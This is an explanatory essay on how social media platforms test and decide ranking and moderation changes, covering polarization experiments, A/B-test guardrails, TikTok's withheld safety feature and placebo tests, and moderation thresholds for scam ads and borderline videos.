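*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of changing only the position of hostile political posts, whereas switching between whole feeds changes hundreds of things at once. The researchers used a browser extension, which didn't require X's permission, to intercept the ranked X feeds of 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024 and move these posts up or down before people saw them.

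According to an earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then spent a week moving these posts down for some people and adding more of them for others. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

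Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised their ratings by 2.1 degrees, and seeing more lowered them by 2.5 degrees. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in these feelings in the United States. The estimates are imprecise, and the true effect of seeing fewer hostile posts could plausibly be between 0.2 and 4.1 degrees.

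The extension also put short surveys into the feed. People who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger at that moment on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more reported about 5 points more. In a survey after the experiment, the researchers found no significant difference in emotions. Attitudes to the other party had shifted by then, but the researchers measured them only a day after the experiment ended, so they can't tell how long the change lasted.

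These results make it more likely that the content of political posts, rather than some side effect of changing feeds, affects people's feelings. But Piccardi and colleagues recruited only Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and saw a fair amount of politics there, in the months before an election. These people were probably easier to influence in this way than people who use X mainly to follow sports.

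### A longer test on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tried the same technique for six months, from September 2024, on Facebook, Reddit and X. They chose three ranking methods through a competition and added two of their own. They then randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to one of the five methods or to the platforms' normal ranking. The methods were:

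- moving up "bridging" posts, which show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning;
- moving up bridging posts and moving down insults and outrage;
- replacing political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value;
- replacing political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of the two parties;
- adding news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political views.

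Together, the five methods reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. On the thermometer, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Two methods had statistically significant effects individually. Moving bridging posts up and outrage down reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations, and adding news reduced it by 0.044. The other three estimates were also reductions but could have been due to chance.

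An overall effect this small would be weak evidence by itself, but it is more credible because Piccardi and colleagues found a similar effect with a different method. Stray and colleagues also cite an experiment in which subscribing to news outlets from the other side reduced people's hostility by about one degree.

The researchers found no significant change in support for political violence, empathy for the other side, knowledge of the news or well-being, but participants became slightly more trusting of people in general. All the participants used computers, and the researchers could not change what they saw on their phones, where most social media use takes place, so the true effect of changing a whole feed may be larger. But six months of treatment did not produce a noticeably bigger shift than Piccardi and colleagues' single week. The experiments differ too much for a close comparison,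 but they give little reason to expect such effects to keep growing.

The results for time spent are relevant to companies' frequent claim that a healthier feed would drive users away. On average, people spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. If X's ranking had already been the best possible for holding attention, changing it should have reduced time spent there. X may therefore be able to reduce hostility without losing engagement. Facebook's loss was small, but a company with billions of users might still notice it.

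### Deciding whether a change is good

Experiments can measure how far people's views moved, but somebody has to judge whether the change was good. Participants in Stray and colleagues' experiment became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Anyone worried about blind loyalty will welcome both changes, while a party organiser may see the second as a loss. Hostility can also be justified. If a party's leaders have done something disgraceful, a person who learns about it ought to feel colder towards them, and a ranking that keeps her feelings warm has not obviously helped her. Stray and colleagues say their aim was to make political conflict more constructive without eliminating it. A warmer thermometer rating could mean that someone has dropped a prejudice or that they have stopped paying attention.

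The conservative shift on X raises a similar problem because it is measured against the chronological feed, which some people will treat as neutral even though it favours whoever posts most often. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by nearly two to one in the ranked feed, partly because the sample contained more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. A conservative and a liberal could accept every figure in the experiment and still judge the shift differently. The conservative could say that the ranking made the feed a little more balanced, and the liberal could answer that X had overridden people's choices about whom to follow.

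Gauthier and colleagues measured people's opinions but not the quality of their reasons. It would help to also know how people changed their minds. Someone who revises her opinion of the war in Ukraine after reading good arguments has not been wronged, whichever side she ends up on. If she revises it because she keeps seeing false or misleading posts, she has a complaint even if her new opinion is right.

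Improving one outcome can also make another worse. When Stray and colleagues asked participants about their recent experiences on social media, those who saw the new rankings reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. Adding news had one of the largest effects on hostility, but it also worsened reported experiences by 0.068 standard deviations. The researchers don't know why, though news is often depressing. A company could adopt this ranking to improve relations between the parties, or reject it because its users would enjoy the site less.

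## Choosing how changes are tested and approved

Large services test too many changes for managers to debate each trade-off from scratch, so they usually set rules beforehand for which results will count as success. Those rules can then also apply to changes meant to protect people.

### From proposal to release

The process starts when a person or, now, sometimes a program proposes a change, such as a new weight or a stricter filter. *AutoLR* (2026) describes AI agents that propose and evaluate changes to recommender systems, while people control A/B tests and full release. The agents completed 1,586 evaluations, but they sometimes kept a change that had scored well by luck and used it as the baseline for the next change, so some of the apparent progress could not be reproduced. Human teams can make the same mistake, which is one reason to have strict rules about what counts as an improvement.

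Engineers then run an A/B test and compare many figures for the two groups of users. Some figures will usually improve while others get worse. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, explain how Spotify turns these figures into a recommendation to release a change or not. It uses four kinds of metric:

- success metrics, which the team wants to improve, such as minutes of music played;
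- guardrail metrics, which may not fall by more than a set margin, such as minutes of podcasts played;
- deterioration metrics, which should not get worse, such as the share of users whose app crashes;
- quality metrics, which check the experiment itself, for instance whether the groups are the intended sizes.

A decision rule specifies which combinations of results lead to release. A typical rule requires at least one success metric to improve and every guardrail metric to stay within its limit.

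A deterioration test blocks a change only if there is clear evidence of harm, while a guardrail test blocks it unless there is clear evidence that any harm is smaller than a set margin. Suppose a test includes only 400 teenagers, and the results are consistent with anything from a 10% fall to a 20% rise in their complaints. The change would pass a deterioration test, because the harm is unproven, but fail a guardrail test with a margin of 5%, because the rise could be larger than that. Choosing between the tests again involves inductive risk, since someone has to decide whether it would be worse to approve a harmful change or block an acceptable one.

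Adding guardrails also makes a harmless change more likely to fail at least one of them. If a harmless change has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it has a 59% chance of passing all five. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore make each test more sensitive when there are more guardrails, which usually means including more users.

After release, a team may keep a holdout group on the old version for months. This helps catch harm that builds up over several releases. Suppose a guardrail allows each change to raise reports of harmful content by up to 1%. Ten changes that each raise reports by 0.9% would all pass, and together they would raise reports by 9.4%. The team could measure the total by comparing other users with a holdout group that received none of the ten changes.

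### Which figure is the goal and which is the guardrail

Suppose a video service tests a filter that cuts reports of harmful content by 5% and viewing time by 0.5%, and the test is large enough to measure both effects precisely. Three teams could reach different decisions from these results:

| Success metric | Guardrail | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer reports | Viewing time may fall by up to 1% | Release |
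| Fewer reports | Viewing time may fall by up to 0.2% | Drop |
| More viewing time | Reports may rise by up to 1% | Drop |

The third team drops the filter because viewing time did not rise. Its guardrail prevents reports from getting much worse, but nothing in its rule rewards making them better. The second team wants fewer reports but won't give up 0.5% of viewing time to get them. For someone who watches an hour a day, that is 18 seconds. (All three teams also assume that fewer reports mean less harm. Hiding the report button would lower the figure as well.)

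A company can make some guardrail metrics compulsory for every experiment while letting each team choose its own success metric. If viewing time is compulsory and reports of harm are not, a safety team must show that its change doesn't reduce viewing, but a growth team doesn't have to check whether its change increases reports of harm.

Facebook faced a similar choice in 2020. Its staff had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad and demote them. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, quote an internal summary saying that "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", meaning visits to Facebook. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds but didn't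 reduce sessions, and the company approved it.

A Facebook spokesman said that the company never changes News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent. Even if that is true, the sessions metric could still have a lot of influence, because a guardrail can block changes that were proposed for other reasons.

States suing TikTok have made similar claims about its safety tools. In 2023 TikTok introduced a default screen-time limit of 60 minutes a day for minors, who could easily bypass it. According to internal material from Kentucky's lawsuit, reviewed by Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) in *States probed TikTok for years*, TikTok judged the tool by whether it was "improving public trust" through media coverage. In tests, teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. The lawsuit also alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the limit cut teenagers' use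 by more than 10% (Manila Bulletin, 2024). If so, TikTok would have reconsidered the 60-minute limit once average use fell below about 98 minutes.

TikTok replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. The Hawai‘i Attorney General's *Complaint; Summons* (2025) alleges more broadly that TikTok strictly limits any change, including a safety change, that could reduce time on the app.

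### What a short test can miss

The Swiss retailer's test of its product panel lasted twelve days, which is long enough to count purchases. Other effects take longer to appear. Suppose a new ranking raises daily use from 60 minutes to 63 but annoys people enough that an extra 2% leave each month. A two-week test would show a gain of nearly 5%. By the end of the third month, total use would be lower than under the old ranking, because 63 × 0.98³ is 59.3, which is less than 60.

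Facebook saw early results of this kind when it turned off News Feed ranking for some users. According to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021), these users spent more time scrolling in search of something interesting and so saw more adverts, which raised revenue. They also hid 50% more posts. A team that looked only at time and revenue would have called this a success, although the irritation might have driven people away over a longer period.

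Rare harms are difficult to detect even in a long test. If a serious harm normally affects 10 in 100,000 users and a new version raises the risk by half, a test with 100,000 people in each group would find, on average, 15 cases with the new version and 10 with the old one. A gap of five often arises by chance. Some harms, such as lost sleep, don't appear in the company's data unless somebody asks users about them.

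There are good reasons to make some holdouts large and run them for a long time, but doing so leaves more people without an improvement, and for longer. This matters little if the improvement is a faster menu, but it can matter a great deal if it is a safeguard.

### The safeguard that TikTok withheld

In December 2021 TikTok announced that it was testing ways to break up repetitive recommendations on subjects, such as loneliness and extreme dieting, that could be harmful "if viewed in clusters". By early 2022 it had given the safer version to about 90% of its American users. TikTok kept the other 10%, roughly 15 million people, on the old version as a control group, according to a confidential company document described in Bloomberg's *TikTok Withheld a Safety Feature From Millions* (August 2026).

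One of them was a 16-year-old boy in New York State, whose account TikTok's system selected at random on 25 January 2022. He died by suicide the following month. TikTok's safety and algorithm teams wrote the document in March 2023, after Bloomberg reporters asked the company about teenagers' safety. They reviewed 7,563 videos from his last two weeks and found that 73% had sad or troubled themes but stayed within TikTok's rules, while almost 10% broke them. They wrote that the company's measures against such repetition "did not take effect on this user by design".

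The document also explains the size of the group as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact on DAU", as quoted by Carville (2026) in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*. DAU stands for daily active users, the number of people who open the app on a given day. TikTok told Bloomberg that the test was routine and checked whether safety changes were working as intended. Both accounts could be true, because one holdout group can provide data on both safety and use.

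Nobody has shown that the experiment caused the boy's death. The public doesn't know how well the safeguard worked, and he might have seen many of the same videos with it switched on. The videos that broke TikTok's rules should not have appeared in either version. In May 2023 TikTok told Congress that it did not believe use of its platform had caused users to take their own lives. A judge dismissed the boy's parents' lawsuit in 2025, ruling that a federal law, Section 230, shielded the company, and their appeal is pending, according to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”*.

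But a company can wrong people by exposing them to a risk, whether or not the risk leads to harm. That applies to all 15 million people in the group, though most of them presumably never came across a run of such videos.

### Controls that did nothing

On 7 October 2026, a court unsealed further allegations that New York's attorney general had added to the state's lawsuit against TikTok. They concern "Algo Refresh", a tool for resetting recommendations. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports the state's claim that TikTok gave thousands of users, including children, a version that did nothing, and that these users believed they had reset their feeds. The state says that TikTok ran such tests repeatedly in 2023 and compared how long people stayed and how much advertising revenue they brought in.

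According to the lawsuit, a product manager for digital well-being wrote in an internal chat that the tool was about transparency and control, and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that."

TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations. It says it regularly tests new features, as most companies do, to understand how they work in the real world. In a court filing, it confirmed running tests in which some users "continued to receive the original experience" but denied that this made the platform less safe for them, according to Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026).

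People who press a reset button may feel better, or use the app differently, because they think they have done something. Comparing a working button with a placebo separates that effect from the effect of the new recommendations. But patients in a placebo trial normally know that they might receive the placebo, and if New York's account is right, these users didn't know. A user who had asked for help and believed she had received it would also have had less reason to try anything else, such as deleting the app.

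### When it is acceptable to withhold a safeguard

A holdout, a group of users who don't receive a change, may be the only way to learn whether a safeguard works. If TikTok had changed everyone's feed at once and users had then become happier, they might have been happier because spring had arrived. Safeguards can also backfire. Breaking up a run of sad videos might protect one person but cut another off from people who understand her.

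The control group also received the same feed that everyone had received a few months earlier. If TikTok had never built the safeguard, all of its users would have gone without it, and there would have been no experiment to condemn. It would be bad if companies responded by building fewer safeguards or no longer testing them. But this defence doesn't explain why millions of users had to wait up to a year for a safeguard that most people already had.

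Medical researchers also give some patients a new treatment and withhold it from others, and ethics committees allow this under certain conditions. There should be real uncertainty about which group will do better. The patients, or their parents, should normally agree to take part. In trials with serious risks, independent monitors should be able to stop the trial early if one group is clearly doing worse. These conditions are a reasonable standard for a test involving teenagers and videos about despair, though a test of button colours need not meet all of them.

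In early 2022, TikTok could fairly claim that it didn't know how much the safeguard would help, but it had already said publicly that clusters of such videos could be harmful. Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* points out that Google first tries new features on a small group, and takes the release to 90% of users as a sign that TikTok already thought this one was promising. If the company thinks the new version is probably better, a 90/10 split is at least kinder to users than 50/50, but it also means the company had largely decided which version people should have.

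The size of the group is harder to defend. Suppose half of TikTok's 150 million American users open the app on a given day. Comparing a control group of 15 million users with the other 135 million would measure the safeguard's effect on that share to within about 0.03 percentage points. With a control group of 1.5 million, the margin of error would be about 0.08 points. Including the other 13.5 million people would therefore have reduced the margin of error by only about 0.05 points. A study of rare harms would have had a better reason to include them, but the document's explanation refers to daily users and other "core metrics".

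The document recommends cutting the control group to less than 1% of users and keeping each person in it for seven days instead of six months or a year. That would greatly reduce each person's exposure, but a seven-day test is poor at detecting slow effects. An update to the document warned that even the smaller group left at least 1.8 million Americans without the safeguard.

There is no sign that TikTok asked the control group for consent. Its December 2021 announcement mentioned testing but did not disclose that millions of people would go without the protection, according to a letter from Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2026). Asking for consent can distort an experiment, because people who know what is being measured may behave differently. TikTok could have avoided part of the problem by leaving out the people least able to consent. A former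 leader on its trust and safety team, who worked there at the time but hadn't known about the test, told Bloomberg that the test should have excluded minors and dangerous content and that the control group was much too large.

The published accounts don't mention a stopping rule either. The senators asked TikTok whether it had assessed the risks beforehand. One possible stopping rule would switch the safeguard on for any person if more than a third of their videos in a day had troubled themes. Researchers would lose some data about what happened to that person next, but they could still compare how many people in each group reached the limit, which would directly measure whether the safeguard worked.

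Companies can answer some questions without withholding anything from users. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026) describes how Netflix uses past records to estimate how much engagement it would lose by removing a row of titles from its home page. Across 11 A/B tests in which Netflix removed rows, the estimates accounted for about 82% of the variation in the results. Netflix still needed those tests to check the method, and rows of films are much easier to study than distress. But a company could use such estimates to narrow down what it has to test on people. It could also introduce a safeguard in stages over a few weeks, choosing at random who gets it first, so that everyone has it soon and the company can still compare people with and without it in the meantime.

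The senators accepted that companies commonly test whether a safeguard works, but they objected to TikTok "trying to put the price tag on safety". Measuring how much a safeguard reduces use isn't always wrong, since a sharp fall might mean that the safeguard is hiding harmless videos or sending people to a less careful rival. But the people who bear the risk of such a test gain little from it. A hospital that wanted to know how much operating time hand-washing takes wouldn't stop a tenth of its surgeons from washing their hands for a year.

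Pixel Envy asks whether TikTok would have withdrawn the safeguard if daily use had fallen. If no plausible fall would have led TikTok to withdraw it, the company didn't need a large control group to measure one. If a 1% fall would have been enough, TikTok was prepared to give up the protection to avoid it, and someone at the company should have been willing to say so before the test began.

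## Deciding what to do with controversial content

TikTok's safeguard left sad videos on the service and only broke up long runs of them. Platforms have several measures like this that fall between promoting an item and removing it:

| Measure | What happens to the item |
|---|---|
| No action | It competes for places like any other item |
| Label | It keeps its place, with information added |
| Age limit | Adults see it as before, but younger users can't open it |
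| Demotion | It loses part of its score, so fewer people see it |
| Exclusion from recommendations | Only people who search for it or follow its author see it |
| Removal | Nobody sees it |

A label restricts the author least, but it helps only the people who read it. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, from December 2019, describes panels of basic scientific information that appear with videos that discourage MMR vaccination. Age limits work only if the company knows how old its users are. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act*, from April 2026, states that Meta's measures for enforcing its own minimum age of 13 on Instagram and Facebook did not seem effective.

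Companies also combine these measures. On 2 December 2026, Meta announced that realistic AI-generated images, video and audio must carry a label, and that it would limit the reach of items without one. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta will notify creators when it limits their reach, and that they can add the label or ask for a review. Meta uses the demotion to enforce the labeling requirement, so a creator who adds a label loses no reach.

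### How to set a threshold

A platform has to find controversial items before it can act on them. It normally uses a classifier, a model that estimates the probability that an item belongs to a category such as "scam". If the classifier is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 adverts it scores at 70% are scams, but nobody knows which ones. Someone therefore has to set a threshold for acting, which is again a problem of inductive risk.

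Decision theory offers a simple rule. Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, C the cost of acting against a harmless item, and H the harm of failing to act against a harmful one. If the platform acts, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × H. Acting is therefore better when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + H) > C, so the platform should act when

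p > C / (C + H)

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two losses, C and H. If they are equal, the threshold is 50%. If C is 19 times H, it is 95%.

| Threshold | Judgement it implies |
|---|---|
| 20% | A missed harm is 4 times as bad as a wrongful action |
| 50% | The two are equally bad |
| 80% | A wrongful action is 4 times as bad as a missed harm |
| 95% | A wrongful action is 19 times as bad |
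| 99% | A wrongful action is 99 times as bad |

Anyone who knows a company's threshold can use the rule in reverse to find the ratio the company is acting on. The staff may never have thought about that ratio, and may have picked 95% because it sounded careful. The calculation goes wrong if the classifier is badly calibrated, for example if only 80% of the adverts it scores at 95% are scams.

Milder measures call for lower thresholds. Suppose a marketplace assigns 100 points of harm to a fake listing and 100 points to the removal of an honest one. Excluding a fake from recommendations reduces its harm to 20 points. Excluding an honest listing also does 20 points of harm, because people who search for the seller's shop can still find it. If p is the probability that a listing is fake, the expected harm is 100 × p from doing nothing, 20 from exclusion, and 100 × (1 − p) from removal. The marketplace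 should therefore leave a listing alone when p is below 20%, exclude it from recommendations when p is between 20% and 80%, and remove it when p is above 80%.

### Meta's rules for suspected scam adverts

In November 2025, Reuters reported that Meta used a threshold of this kind (*Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, Pulitzer Prizes). According to internal documents, Meta's systems estimated how likely each advertiser was to be committing fraud, and Meta banned only those with an estimate of at least 95%. By the rule above, Meta was treating a ban on an honest advertiser as 19 times worse than letting a fraudulent one keep advertising.

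Suppose Meta rates 100 advertisers as 90% likely to be fraudsters. If the ratings are accurate, banning them all would stop 90 fraudsters and shut out 10 honest businesses. Meta's threshold for a ban is higher than 90%, so it would ban none of them. That could be the right choice if a ban would bankrupt the honest businesses and the fraudsters were selling poor-quality sunglasses. It would be much harder to defend if the fraudsters were taking people's savings through fake investments.

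Meta does take some action below 95%. Advertisers compete for space in an auction, and in 2024 Meta began charging likely fraudsters more to win, a practice it calls "penalty bids". This works somewhat like demotion, because suspects lose some auctions to other advertisers. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that in tests over the following months, scam reports fell and advertising revenue declined slightly. Penalty bids are also gentler on honest businesses that come under suspicion. But the adverts that still win are as dangerous as before, and Meta earns more from each of them. A fraudster who delivers nothing may also afford the higher price more easily than a shop that has to buy stock.

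The documents also say that in the first half of 2025, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would lose Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. Revenue lost by blocking legitimate adverts by mistake counted towards this limit. An earlier document put Meta's income from scam adverts with a "higher legal risk" at $3.5 billion every six months, so the limit equalled about 4% of that. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

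Counting lost revenue raises the threshold. The original rule assumes that banning a real fraudster costs nothing. If a company also counts the revenue R that it loses with every ban, whether or not the advertiser is honest, it will act only when

p > (C + R) / (C + H)

With C at 10 and H at 40, the threshold for a ban is 20% if the company ignores revenue. If the company counts revenue and R is 20, the threshold rises to 60%. If R is more than 40, the threshold exceeds 100% and the company never bans anyone, even though the harm to victims hasn't changed.

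A second Reuters report in the Pulitzer Prizes' collection suggests that Meta could have done more. Chinese companies buy adverts on Facebook and Instagram to reach customers abroad. In the second half of 2024, a special team at Meta cut the share of its Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned adverts from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams worldwide.

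Stone also said that the documents gave "a selective view" and that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months. In September 2026 Meta told an American court that its terms do not promise "the impossible task" of keeping every user from ever seeing misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*. The task is impossible, because any workable threshold lets some scams through, but that is no reason to prefer a threshold of 95% to one of 80%.

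In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the European Commission said Meta had failed to protect Europeans from scam adverts. It suggested that Meta verify its advertisers, make scams easier to report and exchange warnings with banks. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had taken down 159 million adverts in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*.

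The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, or over $12 billion on Meta's 2025 revenue. In one of the documents Reuters saw, Meta anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion, while it was earning about $7 billion a year from the adverts with the clearest signs of fraud. A large enough fine would turn part of the victims' losses into a cost for Meta, giving the company a reason to lower its threshold even if it cared only about profit.

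### A higher threshold for ordinary posts

In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta's filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" and called this "a trade-off" (Truth on the Market, 2025). Later that year, according to Particle's *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, Meta reported that its weekly enforcement mistakes had fallen by more than 90%, and that over 90% of its removals on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram were correct. These are averages, so the least certain removals were presumably wrong more than 10% of the time.

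Such figures cover only what Meta took down, but the trade-off also involves what it left up. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports a finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Meta had also relaxed its rules, so the higher threshold may explain only part of the increase.

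### YouTube's borderline videos

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend less borderline content, meaning material that comes close to breaking its rules without clearly doing so. It would also recommend fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting fake miracle cures or claiming that the earth is flat. The change applied to less than 1% of the videos on the site. The affected videos stayed available and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers.

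YouTube asked outside evaluators to judge sample videos, with up to nine opinions on each, and had doctors assess claims about medical treatments. It then trained classifiers on the evaluators' consensus. YouTube reported that by the autumn, after more than 30 changes, the time Americans spent watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to had fallen by 70%.

Demoting a video can evidently take away much of its audience without the video being removed. But the 70% drop doesn't include viewing from subscriptions, searches or links on other sites, so total viewing may have fallen by much less. YouTube also didn't measure whether fewer people came to believe that the earth was flat.

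### YouTube's "public interest" videos

In December 2024 YouTube relaxed its removal rules without announcing the change. The New York Times revealed it six months later in an article republished by The Star as *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025). From 18 December, a "public interest" video could stay up even if half of its content broke the rules, whereas the previous limit was a quarter. These videos include discussions of elections, race, gender, abortion, immigration and censorship.

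This threshold limits how much of a video can break the rules, not how certain YouTube must be that it does. A three-hour discussion can now contain 90 minutes of rule-breaking material, up from 45, while a ten-minute video with six such minutes is over the limit. The proportion is also a poor measure of severity, since a threat takes only a few seconds. In one Korean video of more than three hours, a commentator imagined the country's former president upside down in a guillotine. YouTube approved the video because most of the discussion was about his impeachment and arrest, and because the wish for his execution was "not feasible".

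YouTube also approved a video that wrongly claimed that Covid vaccines alter people's genes. Its training material counted several things in the video's favour, including its coverage of recent news, its mentions of political figures and the fact that vaccines were "a highly debated topic". (The video later disappeared from the site, and it is unclear why.)

There is a good case for some exception of this kind. During the pandemic, YouTube removed videos of local council meetings, citing medical misinformation, although residents have an obvious interest in what people say to their council. In the formula, C, the loss from wrongly removing such a recording, is high. But H may also be high, because a false claim about vaccines can do more damage in a topical video that many people watch.

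A YouTube spokesperson said the company still aimed to protect free expression "while mitigating egregious harm". YouTube removed 192,586 videos for hateful and abusive content in the first three months of 2025, 22% more than a year earlier. The increase could reflect stricter enforcement or more abuse. YouTube decides separately whether to keep a video and whether to recommend it, so it could leave a misleading video up without recommending it to anyone.

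### Items that are harmful only in quantity

The formula deals with one item at a time, but some items are harmful only when a person sees many of them. Most of the videos TikTok reviewed from the New York teenager's feed were sad but within its rules, so a system that judged each one separately would not have acted on them.

Suppose the harm from watching n extreme-diet videos in a day is n² points. If 30 people each watch one, the total harm is 30. If one person watches all 30, it is 900. The classifier gives each video the same score in both cases. Personalised recommendations make the second case more likely, because someone who watches one such video tends to get more.

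A platform can limit how much of one topic appears in each person's feed, such as no more than three diet videos in any twenty. When YouTube viewers complained of "endless cookie videos" after watching a single recipe, the company took the milder step of recommending videos from a wider range of topics. But the same limit won't suit everyone. A widow may find it comforting to watch one video about grief after another, and a limit would break these up with unrelated videos. To adjust the limit for her, the platform would have to work out that she was grieving, which she may not want it to know.

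Some rules apply to how much one account uploads. According to TechNews' *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」！鎖定 AI 公式化與情緒操弄影片，收緊營利規則*, in July 2026 YouTube stopped channels from earning advertising money if they bulk-upload videos that are repetitive and low-quality, that are emotionally manipulative, or in which AI-generated people discuss sensitive subjects.

Harm can also come from how much time people spend on a platform, whatever they watch. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, also from July 2026, concerns features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. Classifiers that flag bad posts would not detect this kind of problem.

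### When people disagree about what is borderline

Whether something is a scam usually depends on facts, such as whether customers received what they paid for, but a company's definition can still leave out real scams. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, its staff found that only 23% broke the company's rules. The others violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", according to the documents that Reuters saw. A more accurate classifier trained on the same definition wouldn't have caught them.

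There may be no fact about whether a video is borderline. YouTube's classifier in effect predicts whether evaluators would call it borderline, and the company admits that this is "tricky" to determine. If five of nine evaluators say a video about immigration is borderline and four say it isn't, asking more people would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't settle who was right. A different nine might have voted five to four the other way, and the classifier would then have learned the opposite label for the same video.

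A company can try to avoid the argument by using behaviour as a proxy. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, commentator Mick's reading of the code X published in December 2026, describes a rule that X has written but not switched on. The rule would cut a post's score by 70% for people who don't follow its author if the post got more than 7 reposts per 100 likes. X calls this "negativity". Angry posts may well fit that pattern, but so might an appeal to find a missing child, which people would repost without liking.

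FIRE, an American free speech group, recommends "narrow, well-defined, and consistently enforceable rules" for political speech. Such rules leave less to the opinions of staff and are easier to apply fairly. But people can learn exactly where the line is and stay just inside it, as Meta's staff found in the Singapore cases. The borderline category exists to deal with those people, and if it were defined just as precisely, they could learn its limits and avoid it too.

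### The free expression case against demotion

An author can see when a platform has removed her post, but if the platform demotes it, she may notice only that fewer people read it, which could also mean that the post was dull. In October 2026 YouTube said that it would favour original Shorts, its short videos, over re-uploaded clips. Rijo (2026), in *Re-uploaded Shorts lose reach as YouTube favours original clips*, reports that YouTube gave no start date or recovery window, and that affected channels have no screen for checking their status. Meta and X had recently made similar changes, according to MediaPost's *YouTube Alters 'Shorts' Algorithm For Originality*.

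X has become more open about such penalties. Since August 2026, users have been able to check whether their posts are restricted, Social Media Today reported. In September, X added more of this information to a performance report called "Under the Hood" (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares more insight into penalties impacting post reach*).

Critics also object to vague standards. Holtvluwer's opinion piece about the 2019 change, *YouTube attempts to improve recommendations by burying controversial, borderline content*, warned that YouTube would slowly edge unconventional voices out of public debate unless it spelled out clear standards. Mistakes may also fall most heavily on people who already struggle to be heard. EFF, a digital rights group, has long criticised Meta's automated tools and says Facebook has a record of silencing oppressed people. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation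 decisions, found that mistaken removals can disrupt political debate and that Meta had not shown such errors to be isolated. Mistaken demotions are harder to count because fewer authors know about them.

The threshold formula gives the critics another argument. Because a demotion does less damage than a removal, a company can justify it on weaker evidence, and will then make more mistakes. In the marketplace example, three out of four sellers whose listings score 25% are honest, and all of those honest sellers lose trade. The damage also varies. A channel with 100,000 subscribers can survive exclusion from recommendations, but for a newcomer with twelve subscribers it is much like removal.

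### The case for demotion

Supporters of demotion can reply that the right to publish doesn't include a right to be recommended. A library may keep a book about the flat earth without displaying it in the window. Recommending a video is the platform's own act, and many people who see the recommendation never asked for anything like it. Inserra (2025), a free expression specialist at the Cato Institute, welcomed Meta's looser rules but also wrote that Meta should be free to moderate speech as it sees fit. That freedom presumably includes demotion, though demoting something may still be unwise.

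Demotion can also protect speech. A platform that could only promote videos or remove them would probably remove some that it now leaves up.

Much of the objection is to how companies demote content, and companies can fix some of that. Meta's new rule on AI-generated content, for example, comes with notice and a review. YouTube could offer the same for re-uploaded clips, where who posted first is usually a matter of fact. This would help less with political videos. The creator would know that YouTube considered her video borderline, but she might still disagree, and so might four of the nine evaluators.

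### Leaving the ranking alone

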